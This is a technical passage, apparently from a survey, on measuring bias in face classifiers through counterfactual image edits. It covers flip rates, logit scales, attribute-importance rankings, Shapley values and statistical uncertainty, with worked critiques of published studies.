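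Published figures use different denominators, and their names don't always make clear what they measure. Jung and colleagues call the flip rate "counterfactual disparity". Denton and colleagues' formula for "classification sensitivity" keeps the signs and so gives the net flip rate, though they describe it as the likelihood of a flip in either direction. They also report upward flips as a share of the faces that began as "not smiling" (one of two in the example) and downward flips as a share of those that began as "smiling" (two of three). Dash and colleagues report upward flips as a share of all flips (one of three).

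A low flip rate is good only when the edit should not affect the label. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, a 2026 paper on detecting harmful content, uses pairs in which a small edit makes a harmful item harmless, so a good classifier should flip on every pair. It reports the flip rate and the share of pairs in which both labels are correct. The difference is the share of pairs that flip the wrong way. An auditor of a smile classifier could use the same two figures for edits to the mouth to check that the classifier responds to smiles.

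Some audits need a measure for each decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that computes how much a job applicant's score changes when the features that stand in for protected attributes take the values of a privileged group. It flags the decision if that change moves the score across the threshold. An earlier version calculated the fraction of all influences on the score that came from protected features. The researchers tested how well each measure picked out the decisions that flipped, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The size of the score change reached 0.963 and the fraction 0.265. The size of the change was partly bound to do well, because a decision can't flip unless the score moves at least as far as the threshold. But the fraction did worse than chance and would have directed an auditor to the wrong applicants.

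### Denton's smile classifier

Denton and colleagues applied these measures to generated faces, moving each face along an attribute vector by an amount λ between −1 (attribute removed) and 1 (attribute added). For the five attributes they plotted, score sensitivity changed roughly linearly with λ. A half-strength edit had about half the effect of a full one, and removing an attribute moved the average score in the opposite direction from adding it. These results are averages, and individual faces may follow quite different curves.

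The researchers then repeated the analysis using only faces whose original score was between 0.3 and 0.7. Both the effects and the differences between attributes were larger. For these faces, the net flip rate was much larger than the score sensitivity, because a small change in score is often enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Their examples include faces whose label flips as the editor changes youth, blond hair, stubble or makeup, while the mouth looks nearly the same.

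The larger effect near the threshold does not show that the classifier relies more on beards or makeup when it is unsure about a smile. A constant shift in the logit would produce the same pattern, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. For a small shift Δ*u* in the logit, the score changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx s(1-s)\,\Delta u.$$

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95, so the same logit shift changes the score about five times as much at 0.5 as at 0.95. An auditor would have to compare the logits to find out whether the classifier also uses the attribute differently on faces it is uncertain about.

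### Comparing groups on different scales

Comparing changes in the score can show a difference between groups when the logit changes equally in both, or hide a difference when it doesn't. Suppose that adding glasses raises the logit for "smiling" by 0.5 on every face. If faces in one group start with a score of 0.50 and faces in the other start at 0.90, the edit takes them to 0.62 and 0.94. The first group's score sensitivity is then about three times the second's. If both groups' scores instead rose by 0.04, from 0.50 to 0.54 and from 0.90 to 0.94, an auditor comparing scores would find no difference, although the logit rose by 0.16 in the first group and by 0.55 in the second.

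Flip rates also depend on the threshold. In the example with glasses, every label in the first group and none in the second flips at a threshold of 0.6, while the reverse happens at 0.92. If an audit reports only that one group has a higher flip rate, the difference may therefore reflect where the threshold lies relative to the groups' scores.

The right scale depends on the purpose. If a camera takes a picture when the smile score crosses a threshold, the label determines what happens to the person, so flips are the relevant measure. If a program compares scores to choose the best frame from a burst, differences in score matter even when no label changes. The logit is more useful for testing whether the classifier responds to the attribute the same way in both groups. An auditor who reports a difference between groups should at least check whether it persists on another scale and give the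 groups' average scores before the edit.

An auditor who receives only scores from a sigmoid classifier can recover the logit as ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), but rounding makes this unreliable near 0 and 1. A reported score of 0.99 could come from any logit between about 4.2 and 5.3, a range twice as wide as the shift in the example.

### Gender Slopes and services that return few scores

Commercial services often return scores for only some labels. Joo and Kärkkäinen tested four services (Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Clarifai). Each can assign thousands of labels but gives a confidence value only for those it detects. If an edit makes the label "nurse" disappear, the auditor knows that the score has fallen but not by how much.

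Missing scores can distort the measured effect of an edit. Suppose a service returns a label only when its score is at least 0.5, and an edit lowers the scores of three faces by 0.10 each, from 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The first score drops to 0.45, so the service no longer returns it. If the auditor averages the remaining scores, the average falls by only 0.02, from 0.72 to 0.70. Counting the missing score as zero gives a fall of 0.25. Using only faces that have a score both times gives the correct fall of 0.10 here, but it leaves out the face closest to the threshold, where effects on the score tend to be largest.

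Labels avoid this problem, since the auditor always knows whether the service returned one. Joo and Kärkkäinen therefore based their analysis on labels, and report that using the confidence values made little difference. They collected photographs for 129 occupations through Google's image search, about 250 for each, and made more than 300,000 edited versions with their Fader network. For gender they used seven evenly spaced steps from feminine (−2) to masculine (2), and for race five steps from Black to White. At each step *k* they calculated *y*ₖ, the share of images that received a given label, and divided it by the share at the neutral middle step, *y*_c:

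$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{y_c}$$

The slope of a straight line fitted to these values is the service's sensitivity for that label. A gender slope of 0.1 means that each added unit of masculinity raises the label's frequency by about a tenth of its value on neutral faces.

IBM's "scientist" label had a slope of 0.254. If the line passes through 1 at the neutral face, the label was about three times as frequent on the most masculine versions as on the most feminine. Clarifai's slope for the same label was 0.070. Other labels that became more frequent as faces became more masculine include Clarifai's "film director" (0.342), Amazon's "attorney" (0.113) and Google's "engineer" (0.038). "Nurse" became less frequent at Google (−0.073), IBM (−0.046) and Amazon (−0.031), as did "secretary" at Google (−0.140) and Clarifai (−0.273).

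Joo and Kärkkäinen say these results closely follow the actual gender gaps in many occupations, and suggest that the services learned them from pictures on the web. In their own image search, 86% of the people shown for "nurse" were women. This explanation is plausible, but the services' training data are not public, and some labels do not fit it, such as IBM's "laborer" and "workman", which became slightly more frequent on feminine faces.

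Dividing by the neutral frequency lets the researchers compare common and rare labels, but it also makes the slope larger for rare labels. A label that goes from 2% to 3% of images over one unit has a slope of 0.5. One that goes from 40% to 44% has a slope of 0.1, although four times as many images are affected. The slope also doesn't show flips that cancel out, because *y*ₖ − *y*_c is the net flip rate between the neutral face and step *k*. If a service added "nurse" to some faces and removed it from as many others, the slope would be zero.

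The slope depends heavily on the range of the edits. Four of the seven gender steps lie outside the range of the Fader network's training images, and a fitted line gives the most weight to the points at its ends. If the response is linear, these four steps account for 93% of the slope, so the result depends mostly on faces more feminine or masculine than the network's training labels. A straight line can also be the wrong shape for the response. The largest slope in the study is −0.69, for IBM's "woman orator" on the race scale. A line with that slope through the neutral value would give the label a negative frequency on the whitest faces, which is impossible.

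The researchers conclude that the services are generally less sensitive to race than to gender, but the evidence for this is weaker than the label counts make it appear. Their tables list 68 labels for gender and 36 for race, with none of the race labels from Amazon. These tables include only labels with a *p*-value below 0.001, which is harder to reach with fewer steps. If the *p*-values come from the fitted points themselves, a label's score needs a correlation of at least 0.95 with the attribute when there are seven points, and 0.99 when there are five. One unit of race on the editor's scale may also be a smaller visible change than one unit of gender.

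Someone with access to a classifier's internals can calculate a slope without editing any images. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Ngong, Maughan and Near, 2022) describes a method that uses two gradients, which are lists of how much a tiny change in each input feature would change a model's output. One gradient is for the classifier, and the other is for a separate model that predicts the person's protected group. The method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large when the features that indicate group membership also strongly affect the prediction. The method can run on every prediction after deployment and raise an alarm when the sum is too high. But an outside auditor could not use it on any of the four commercial services, because it needs the classifier itself.

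### Net bias and the "attractive" classifier

Dash and colleagues measure bias by the net flip rate. They trained a classifier to predict CelebA's "attractive" label, took 10,000 test images and edited the hair colour, skin or fringe of those that did not already have the attribute being added. Positive values in the last column mean the edit made the label "attractive" more common.

| Edit | Labels changed | Share of changes that were to "attractive" | Net flip rate |
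|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Increased brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

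Brown hair with pale skin has the largest net rate, at 0.164. With this edit, 17.5% of all images changed to "attractive" (0.186 × 0.942) and 1.1% changed the other way. Brown hair alone has a net rate of 0.041, so most of the effect appears only when the edit also makes the skin pale. The same is true of black hair.

The paper is inconsistent about blond hair with pale skin. According to its text, 74% of the changed labels went from "attractive" to "not attractive", but according to its table, 73.8% went the other way. The table is almost certainly right. Its figures produce the published net rate (0.155 × (0.738 − 0.262) = 0.074), whereas the direction given in the text would make that rate negative. A later table also has a positive value for this edit, and the researchers conclude that the classifier favours pale skin with all three hair colours.

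Changing the brightness moved 9.6% of labels in each direction, so its net rate is almost zero. The share of people called attractive barely changes, even though nearly one person in five gets a different label. The signed measure is useful for finding a consistent preference, but it is not enough on its own to measure how much the classifier depends on an attribute.

The paper nevertheless offers a proof that a classifier with zero bias on this measure is counterfactually fair. That cannot be right, because counterfactual fairness, as Jung and colleagues put it, requires the prediction to stay the same for every image, whereas bias can be zero when upward and downward flips cancel out. The brightness row illustrates the problem, although brightness is not a sensitive attribute. Its bias is −0.001, and one more upward flip for every thousand images would make it zero without making the other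 labels any more stable.

The proof starts with the net flip rate, an average over many images, and correctly rewrites it as *P*(*y′* = 1) − *P*(*y* = 1). It then wrongly replaces these two probabilities with the probabilities for one particular image. For a single image and a deterministic classifier, a difference of zero does mean that the label did not change. For an average, it means only that as many labels changed from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0. If no label ever changes, the net rate must be zero. A net rate clearly different from zero is therefore evidence against counterfactual fairness, provided the edits are sound, but a net rate of zero is not evidence for it.

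Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects to a similar inference from groups to individuals. Demographic parity requires only that a classifier give the label equally often in each group. Silva shows that if a classifier meets this condition but takes no account of counterfactuals, one can construct a causal story that fits all the data and in which the classifier treats individuals unfairly. The net flip rate also compares totals, although for the same faces before and after an edit rather than for two groups.

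Adding a fringe, which is a real attribute edit, shows the same pattern as changing brightness, with 10.6% of labels changed and a net rate of 0.005. This result is harder to interpret because mirroring alone flips 7.3% of the labels, so some of the flips after adding a fringe may come from the general instability seen with control edits.

Dash and colleagues also tested age, using the causal graph in which youth affects grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses. Making young people older gave a net rate of −0.136, and making older people younger gave 0.087. The sizes differ partly because the edits start from different people. For example, if most of the older faces scored far below the threshold, few could cross it even if making them younger consistently raised their scores. Averaging the two rates, or reporting only one, would hide this difference.

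### Training the bias away

The researchers then retrained the classifier with an extra penalty, or *regulariser*. With *u* for the logit, *x*_r for the reconstructed original and *x*_c for the edited image, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

$$\text{BCE}\big(y_{\text{true}}, f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\big(u(x_r) - u(x_c)\big)^2,$$

averaged over the training images. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second term penalises any difference between the logits of the two images in a pair, and λ, here a weight rather than the strength of an edit, was set to 1. Because the difference is squared, a rise on one face can't cancel a fall on another.

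| Edit | Net flip rate before | Net flip rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair and pale skin | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 0.077 | −0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 0.154 | 0.012 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.3%. The reduction in bias is substantial, though for blond hair the bias reversed and the classifier now slightly disfavours the edited faces. The paper measures this reduction only by net rates, even though the penalty acts on each pair separately, so it is unclear how many individual labels still change. The same generator made the edited images for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to ignore pale skin, or only this generator's way of producing it. Testing with a different editor would help distinguish the two. The penalty also does not cover attributes that the edits leave unchanged, which is the problem that hair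 length caused for Jung and colleagues.

### Adjusting for other differences between the images

All the measures so far attribute the whole change in the output to the intended edit, including any part that comes from the editor's side effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues use regression to separate the two, with the human ratings of each generated face as inputs. Their basic model for image *i* is

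$$e^i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j^i + \varepsilon^i,$$

where *e* is the classifier's error, each *x*ⱼ is 1 if the image has attribute *j* and 0 if not, and ε is whatever the attributes do not explain. The coefficient βⱼ estimates how much the error would change if attribute *j* changed and the rest stayed the same.

The invented beard example from the discussion of image editors shows how this works. Adding a beard changed the logit by −0.5 on light-skinned faces and by −0.3 on dark-skinned ones, which the editor had also lightened by one unit. With the lightening recorded, the auditor has two equations:

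$$\beta_{\text{beard}} = -0.5, \qquad \beta_{\text{beard}} + \beta_{\text{lightening}} = -0.3.$$

The solution gives the beard an effect of −0.5 in both groups and the lightening an effect of +0.2. A regression can separate the two effects only because some faces got a beard without lighter skin. If the editor had lightened every face by the same amount, no regression could have done this.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions under which βⱼ is the average causal effect of an attribute:

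1. A linear model fits the relationship between the attributes and the outcome reasonably well.
2. The model includes all the relevant attributes, so that there are no hidden confounders.
3. The model does not include any attribute that *x*ⱼ itself influences, because such an attribute would absorb part of the effect.

They add that an experimenter can never be completely sure of meeting these conditions. Their own data only partly meet the first condition, because the difference in error between female and male faces was fairly constant among adults but not among children, teenagers and older people. This is partly why they left children and teenagers out of the main analysis. The earrings that nobody had rated may violate the second condition.

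The second and third conditions conflict. To avoid hidden confounders, the auditor should include as many attributes as possible. But if the edit changes youth and the model also includes grey hair, the coefficient for youth leaves out the part of its effect that comes through hair colour. Whether to count that part depends on whether grey hair is a side effect of the editor or a consequence of age. This cannot be determined from the ratings, so it requires a judgement, which Dash and colleagues make when they draw their causal graph.

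The outcome in this model is an error, not a score, so an attribute can strongly affect the score and still have a coefficient close to zero. Suppose that long hair raises the score for "female" by the same amount on every face. It will then cause more errors on men and fewer on women, and over a balanced sample these effects could nearly cancel. To measure how the attribute affects the score, an auditor can use the logit as the outcome instead, or estimate the effect on errors separately for men and women.

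Balakrishnan and colleagues use a logistic version of the model in their main analysis because an error always lies between 0 and 1. Its coefficients are changes in the log odds of an error, the same kind of scale as the logit. A coefficient of 0.5 would raise an error rate from 50% to 62%, but from 2% to only 3.3%. A large coefficient can therefore correspond to few additional errors if the classifier rarely makes them.

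### Statistical uncertainty

A measured effect depends on which photographs the auditor happened to use. For *n* edited pairs from *n* different photographs, with flip rate *F* and net flip rate *N*, the standard error of the net rate is

$$\text{SE}(N) = \sqrt{\frac{F - N^2}{n}},$$

and about two standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval. For brightness in the study by Dash and colleagues, with 10,000 images, the interval runs from about −0.010 to 0.008. It includes zero, so the data are consistent with no net preference at all. The flip rate of 19.2% is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

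Dash and colleagues call a bias significant when it exceeds 5%, which is a threshold for size rather than a statistical test. The net rate for brown hair alone is 0.041, below their threshold. Even if only half of the 10,000 images originally lacked brown hair, the confidence interval would run from about 0.032 to 0.050, well above zero. The effect is small but almost certainly not due to chance, and whether it is too small to matter is a separate decision.

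Flip rates measured on smaller test sets are much less certain. Jung and colleagues had 230 pairs in CelebA-CF. Their flip rate of 10.3% after ordinary training corresponds to about 24 changed labels, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, shows that the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 15%. The 2.5% after training with the penalty corresponds to about six labels, with an interval from 1% to 6%. That improvement is clear, but another method, LASSI, had a rate of 9.7%, and its apparent advantage over ordinary training is only one or two changed labels. Even if a classifier changed none of the 230 labels, its true flip rate could be slightly above 1%.

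These calculations assume that every pair comes from a different photograph. Suppose that an auditor makes ten bearded versions of each of 100 faces. That gives 1,000 pairs, but if the classifier is unusually sensitive to beards on one face, all ten of its versions will show it. Say the true effect varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between versions of one face with a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.0035 for the average change in score. The correct figure is

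$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{100} + \frac{0.05^2}{1000}} \approx 0.010,$$

about three times as large. An average fall of 0.015 would look well established on the first calculation and could easily be chance on the second. More versions per face would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 faces.

A common remedy is the *bootstrap*. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. Doing this many times shows how much the result varies. When several images share a source, the auditor should draw whole sources, each with all its edited versions, instead of single images. Balakrishnan and colleagues repeated their regression on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Up to eight of their images come from the same starting face, but they do not specify whether they drew single images or whole grids.

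Drawing images individually could make the error bars too small for some attributes and too large for others. Age and facial expression were meant to stay the same within a grid, so eight images of one smiling face provide little more information about smiles than one image does, and drawing them individually would make the error bars too small. Skin tone, hair length and gender vary within each grid. Comparing images of the same face removes much of the variation between faces, so ignoring which images share a face would tend to make the error bars for these attributes too large.

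Testing many labels or attributes at once also produces false findings. With a cut-off of *p* < 0.001, about five of every 5,000 labels that the edits do not affect will still appear significant. The commercial services that Joo and Kärkkäinen tested each have thousands of labels. The researchers also required a slope of more than 0.03 in either direction, which removes trivial effects but gives little protection against noise in rare labels. If only 20 neutral faces receive a label, four more or fewer would change *z* by 0.2. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For a 5% risk of any false finding among 5,000 labels, each *p*-value would have to be below 0.00001.

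Joo and Kärkkäinen also left plain labels such as "Face" and "Red color" out of their tables, though these could have served as controls. If "Red color" becomes more frequent as a face becomes more feminine, the edit has probably changed the picture's colours too, and some of the slopes for occupations may reflect that change. Auditors can also search for affected labels in half of the photographs and measure their slopes in the other half. This avoids the exaggerated slopes that labels passing a cut-off partly by luck tend to have in the data used to find them.

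## Ranking attributes by their effect on the score

To find what a classifier relies on most, an auditor can measure how much each of many attributes affects the score and rank them by the size of that effect, called *attribute importance*. The ranking includes only attributes from a fixed list, such as CelebA's labels, so it can miss an unlisted attribute that strongly affects the classifier. The order also depends on how the auditor defines the size of an effect.

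### Average changes and largest changes

Dash and colleagues first define importance for a single image. Their *counterfactual importance score* for attribute *i* is the classifier's output with the attribute present minus its output with the attribute absent:

$$I_i(x) = f(x_{i \leftarrow 1}) - f(x_{i \leftarrow 0})$$

Averaging this score over all images gives the attribute's importance for the classifier as a whole. For edits that add the attribute, the average equals the score sensitivity if *f* is the score, and the net flip rate if *f* is the label. The researchers used this average to rank CelebA's attributes for their "attractive" classifier, leaving out "male", "young" and "blurry". Pale skin had the strongest effect towards "attractive", and baldness had the strongest effect away from it.

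Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, look for the largest change they can produce. The auditor types in a list of attributes, and the system finds a direction for each one in the latent space of a face generator. It does this with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The system then searches along that direction, adding or removing the attribute, for the edit that moves the classifier furthest towards the opposite answer. A cap on the strength of the edit keeps the image from breaking down. A penalty discourages changes to the thing that the classifier is supposed to detect, because removing a person's glasses would be an uninformative way to fool a glasses classifier. With *x̂ᵢ* for the image at the end of the search, the sensitivity score is

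$$h_i = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\rvert .$$

The method was tested on an age classifier that was deliberately biased. Its training set had 10,000 young people with a fringe and 10,000 older people without one, but only 100 young people without a fringe and 100 older people with one. The method correctly ranked the fringe as the most influential attribute.

The two definitions can rank attributes differently. Suppose that adding a hat raises the "attractive" score by 0.10 on every face, while adding a beard raises it by 0.30 on half of the faces and lowers it by 0.30 on the rest. The hat ranks first by signed average (0.10 against 0), but the beard ranks first by average absolute change (0.30 against 0.10). The search can also affect the ranking. If light makeup raises a face's score by 0.25 but heavy makeup returns it to its original value, comparing the original with the heavily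 made-up version shows no effect, whereas a search can stop at light makeup and record 0.25.

The largest change helps show how easily an attribute could mislead the classifier. But it can't be negative, so side effects and noise will give a positive score even to an attribute the classifier ignores. It also depends on how well the search works. When Luo and colleagues searched over several attributes at once, one optimisation method changed the age classifier's label on 67% of faces and another on only 50%.

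### Changing the classifier's answer first

In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) reverse the procedure. They change the image until the classifier's prediction changes, then measure which attributes are different.

1. Find the latent code that best reproduces a photograph in StyleGAN3, a face generator.
2. Calculate how a small change to each number in the code would affect the classifier's score, and move the code a short step in the direction that pushes the score towards the other answer. Repeat until the score reaches 0.75, if it began below 0.5, or 0.25 otherwise.
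3. Run the original and the final image through a separate detector *g* for each attribute on the list, and record how much each detector's score has changed.

For a yes-or-no attribute *a*, the importance score for one photograph is

$$\phi_a(x, x') = g_a(x') - g_a(x).$$

The researchers averaged the attribute changes over 100 photographs for each of three classifiers, which predicted youth, attractiveness and perceived gender. Before averaging, they reversed the sign of the changes wherever the procedure had lowered the classifier's score. Otherwise, adding an attribute to some faces and removing it from others would cancel out. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were prominent for all three classifiers, and were associated with youth, attractiveness and femininity.

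With this method the auditor doesn't choose the edit, and several attributes can change together. It can therefore reveal a combination that single edits would miss, and it needs only one edited image per photograph to score the whole list. However, a high score means only that an attribute changed when the classifier's answer changed, not that it caused the new answer. Suppose a classifier responds only to lipstick, but the generator can hardly draw lipstick without other makeup. The scores from the lipstick and makeup detectors will both rise, and makeup will rank high although the classifier ignores it. Editing the top-ranked attributes one at a time would help to separate them, if the editor can change one without the others.

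Missing or inaccurate detectors add to the problem. CelebA has no label for hair length, so Goldwasser and Hooker had no detector for it. In one example, the gender classifier's answer changed as the person's hair became much shorter, but none of the importance scores reflected this. In the overall ranking, wavy hair appears to stand in for hair length. A detector can also respond to the wrong feature, for example if it was trained on CelebA's unreliable beard labels. The detector's sigmoid output also magnifies changes on borderline faces.

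The researchers also tried their scores on a simpler youth classifier, a linear model in the generator's latent space. When they altered images to change its answer, a woman's hair became short and a man gained a hint of lipstick, and they concluded that the classifier confuses age with gender. The detectors seem to have described these images correctly, but the resulting ranking alone does not show whether the classifier confused age with gender or the generator changed both together.

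### What makes a ranking unstable

The edits being compared may differ in size. If adding a full beard changes the score by 0.12 and slightly darkening the skin changes it by 0.06, the beard ranks first. But if raters see the beard edit as four steps on a five-point scale and the skin edit as one, the effects per step are 0.03 and 0.06, and the order reverses. Luo and colleagues give all their edit directions the same length in the latent space, but edits of equal length there may not look equally large. An auditor can instead measure how much each edit changed the picture. *CASL* (2026), a paper on interpreting diffusion models, proposes an *Editing Precision Ratio*, which compares the average change in a detector's score for the intended attribute with the changes in other attributes. The ratio reflects both how strongly an edit changes the intended attribute and how little it changes the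 others, but its accuracy depends on the detectors.

The effects of different attributes may also be measured on different people. In their bias tests, Dash and colleagues skipped images that an edit would leave unchanged. If a ranking follows the same rule, the effect of adding lipstick will come mostly from men, and the effect of removing a beard will come entirely from people who have one. The two effects may then differ because the people differ. The formula for *I* avoids this if the auditor makes a version of every face with each attribute and one without it, although image editors may handle some of those faces badly.

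Methods that rely on correlation can give misleading results when attributes often appear together in photographs. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, so the average effect of colour was zero, but a method based on correlation gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Photographs are harder to edit than drawn bars because the image generator used to edit them may have learned the correlation too, and add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge.

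Some attributes also exclude each other. Making black hair blond removes the black hair, so the effect of "blond" depends on the colour it replaces. For an attribute with *N* possible values, Goyal and colleagues choose one as the baseline and subtract its average score from the average score of the others. Their printed formula divides the sum over the others by *N*, although there are only *N* − 1 of them, so even an attribute with no effect would get a nonzero score.

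If an attribute affects groups in opposite ways, its average effect depends on the proportion of each group in the sample. Suppose a beard raises a man's "attractive" score by 0.15 and lowers a woman's by the same amount. The average effect is zero in a balanced sample, 0.09 if 80% of the faces are men, and −0.03 if 60% are women, which is roughly the proportion in CelebA. Changing the sample could move the beard from the bottom of the ranking to near the top without any change in the classifier.

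### Interactions and the Shapley value

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one attribute depends on whether another is present. Suppose that a classifier gives a face these scores:

| Attributes added | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.35 |
| B only | 0.35 |
| Both A and B | 0.90 |

Adding either attribute alone raises the score by 0.05, so each gets an importance of 0.05. Adding both raises the score by 0.60, which is 0.50 more than the two importances combined. The sigmoid alone does not explain this gap, because if the attributes' separate effects on the logit were additive, the score with both would be only 0.40.

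The ranking also depends on the starting image. On a face with both A and B, removing either one lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.35, so each has an effect of 0.55. A third attribute that always lowers the score by 0.20 would rank above A and B on faces with neither, but below them on faces with both.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages over the order in which the attributes are added. If A comes first, it contributes 0.05 and B then contributes 0.55. If B comes first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging the two orders gives

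$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0.55) = 0.30.$$

For a set *N* of *n* attributes, let *v*(*S*) be the score after adding the attributes in the subset *S*. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the attributes in *S* come before *i*. The values add up to the total change in score, which is 0.60 here. An attribute that never changes the score gets zero, and two attributes that contribute equally in every combination get equal values.

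*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula, which is more often applied to pixels, to attributes of faces. In one example, making a generated face balder, older and more masculine, with less makeup and less blond hair, lowered its score for "attractive" from 0.73 to 0.12. The formula attributes 0.34 of the fall to baldness, 0.28 to looking older, 0.03 to the hair colour and 0.02 to the makeup. Looking more masculine raised the score by 0.07. Together, the contributions give a fall of 0.60, which matches the actual fall of 0.61 apart from rounding.

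The effect of masculinity differs among the paper's three other examples. Reducing masculinity lowered the score of a second face by 0.04. Increasing it lowered the score of a third by 0.05, and reducing it raised the score of a fourth by 0.09. If reducing an attribute has the opposite effect to increasing it, greater masculinity raised the score for two of the four faces and lowered it for the other two. The signed average over all four is close to zero, although the average size of the effect is about 0.06. Four faces are too few to draw conclusions about the classifier in general.

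The calculation needs a score for every combination of attributes. Five attributes require 32 versions of each face, and 20 require more than a million, so auditors with long lists have to sample combinations at random. Many combinations will also be hard for an editor to draw.

In *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) use Shapley values to rank attributes that can take many values, which the formula of Dash and colleagues does not cover. They tested the method on handwritten digits that vary in thickness, brightness and slant. For each combination of attributes, they generated four images with random latent codes and averaged the classifier's scores before calculating importance. An average of four images is noisy, and averaging before calculating importance hides the effects of attributes that raise the score for some images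 and lower it for others.

A Shapley value also doesn't show whether two attributes interact. If A and B each raised the score by 0.30 regardless of the other, the four scores would be 0.30, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90, and each attribute would again get 0.30. To show whether attributes interact, an auditor needs to report the scores for the combinations. Dash and colleagues report bias results for hair colours alone and with pale skin, but not for pale skin alone, so their results don't establish whether the effect of pale skin depends on hair colour.

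Another option is to test separately whether an attribute is sufficient and whether it is necessary for a label, as Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) do in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*. Roughly, an attribute is sufficient if adding it produces the label and necessary if removing it takes the label away. With a threshold of 0.5, A and B are each insufficient on a face that has neither, but each is necessary on a face that has both. A single importance score would not show this difference.

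### Partial dependence and permutation importance

Statisticians faced similar problems with tabular data, where each case is a row of values such as age and income. *Partial dependence* is the average prediction after setting one feature to the same value in every row:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } v\big).$$

For a yes-or-no attribute, *PD*(1) − *PD*(0) equals the average counterfactual importance score if *f* is the score and the auditor makes every image both with and without the attribute. Plotting a separate curve for each row instead of the average gives *individual conditional expectation* curves, which can show that an attribute raises the prediction for some rows and lowers it for others. An auditor can draw the same curves for faces by varying the strength of an edit.

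*Permutation importance* measures how much worse a model's predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. With *L* for the penalty on a wrong prediction and *x̃ᵢ* for row *i* after shuffling feature *j*, it is

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[L(y_i, f(\tilde{x}_i)) - L(y_i, f(x_i))\big].$$

Permutation importance needs the true labels, and it measures lost accuracy instead of a change in score. But *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfect model with squared error as the penalty, the average loss from shuffling equals the average squared change in the prediction. In that case, permutation importance resembles an absolute sensitivity score.

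Shuffling also makes rare attributes look less important, because permutation importance depends partly on how often people differ in an attribute. If 2% of people are bald, shuffling that column changes the value in only about 4% of rows. Baldness could therefore rank near the bottom even if adding it to a face changes the score more than adding any other attribute.

Both methods have trouble with correlated features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy separately from gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. The paper's simulations used ten features of known importance, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others that mattered exactly as much, and often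 above one that mattered more. A linear model ranked the features correctly, and so did all the models when the features were independent. Correlation therefore distorted the rankings only when the model was flexible, and image classifiers are very flexible.

Adding a beard to a woman's face raises the same concern, since hardly any women in CelebA have one. A large change in score may reflect how the classifier behaves on unusual images more than on ordinary photographs. This also applies to many of the attribute combinations used to compute a Shapley value. Some people do have such combinations, though, and the classifier's response to them can matter in an audit.

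Borgonovo and colleagues avoid impossible rows by restricting the shuffle. They transform each feature to follow a bell curve, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the part the prediction missed. In an example with two features correlated at 0.95, the new points stayed among the original data, while ordinary shuffling scattered them far outside. But the restricted version measures only the information a feature doesn't share with the others, which is a drawback for an audit. Suppose a linear classifier relies on lipstick, and the only other feature is heavy makeup. The two have a correlation of 0.80 in CelebA, so restricting the shuffle would reduce the importance of lipstick to 36% of its value under ordinary shuffling (1 − 0.80²), even though the classifier's response to lipstick hasn't changed.

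### Reporting a ranking

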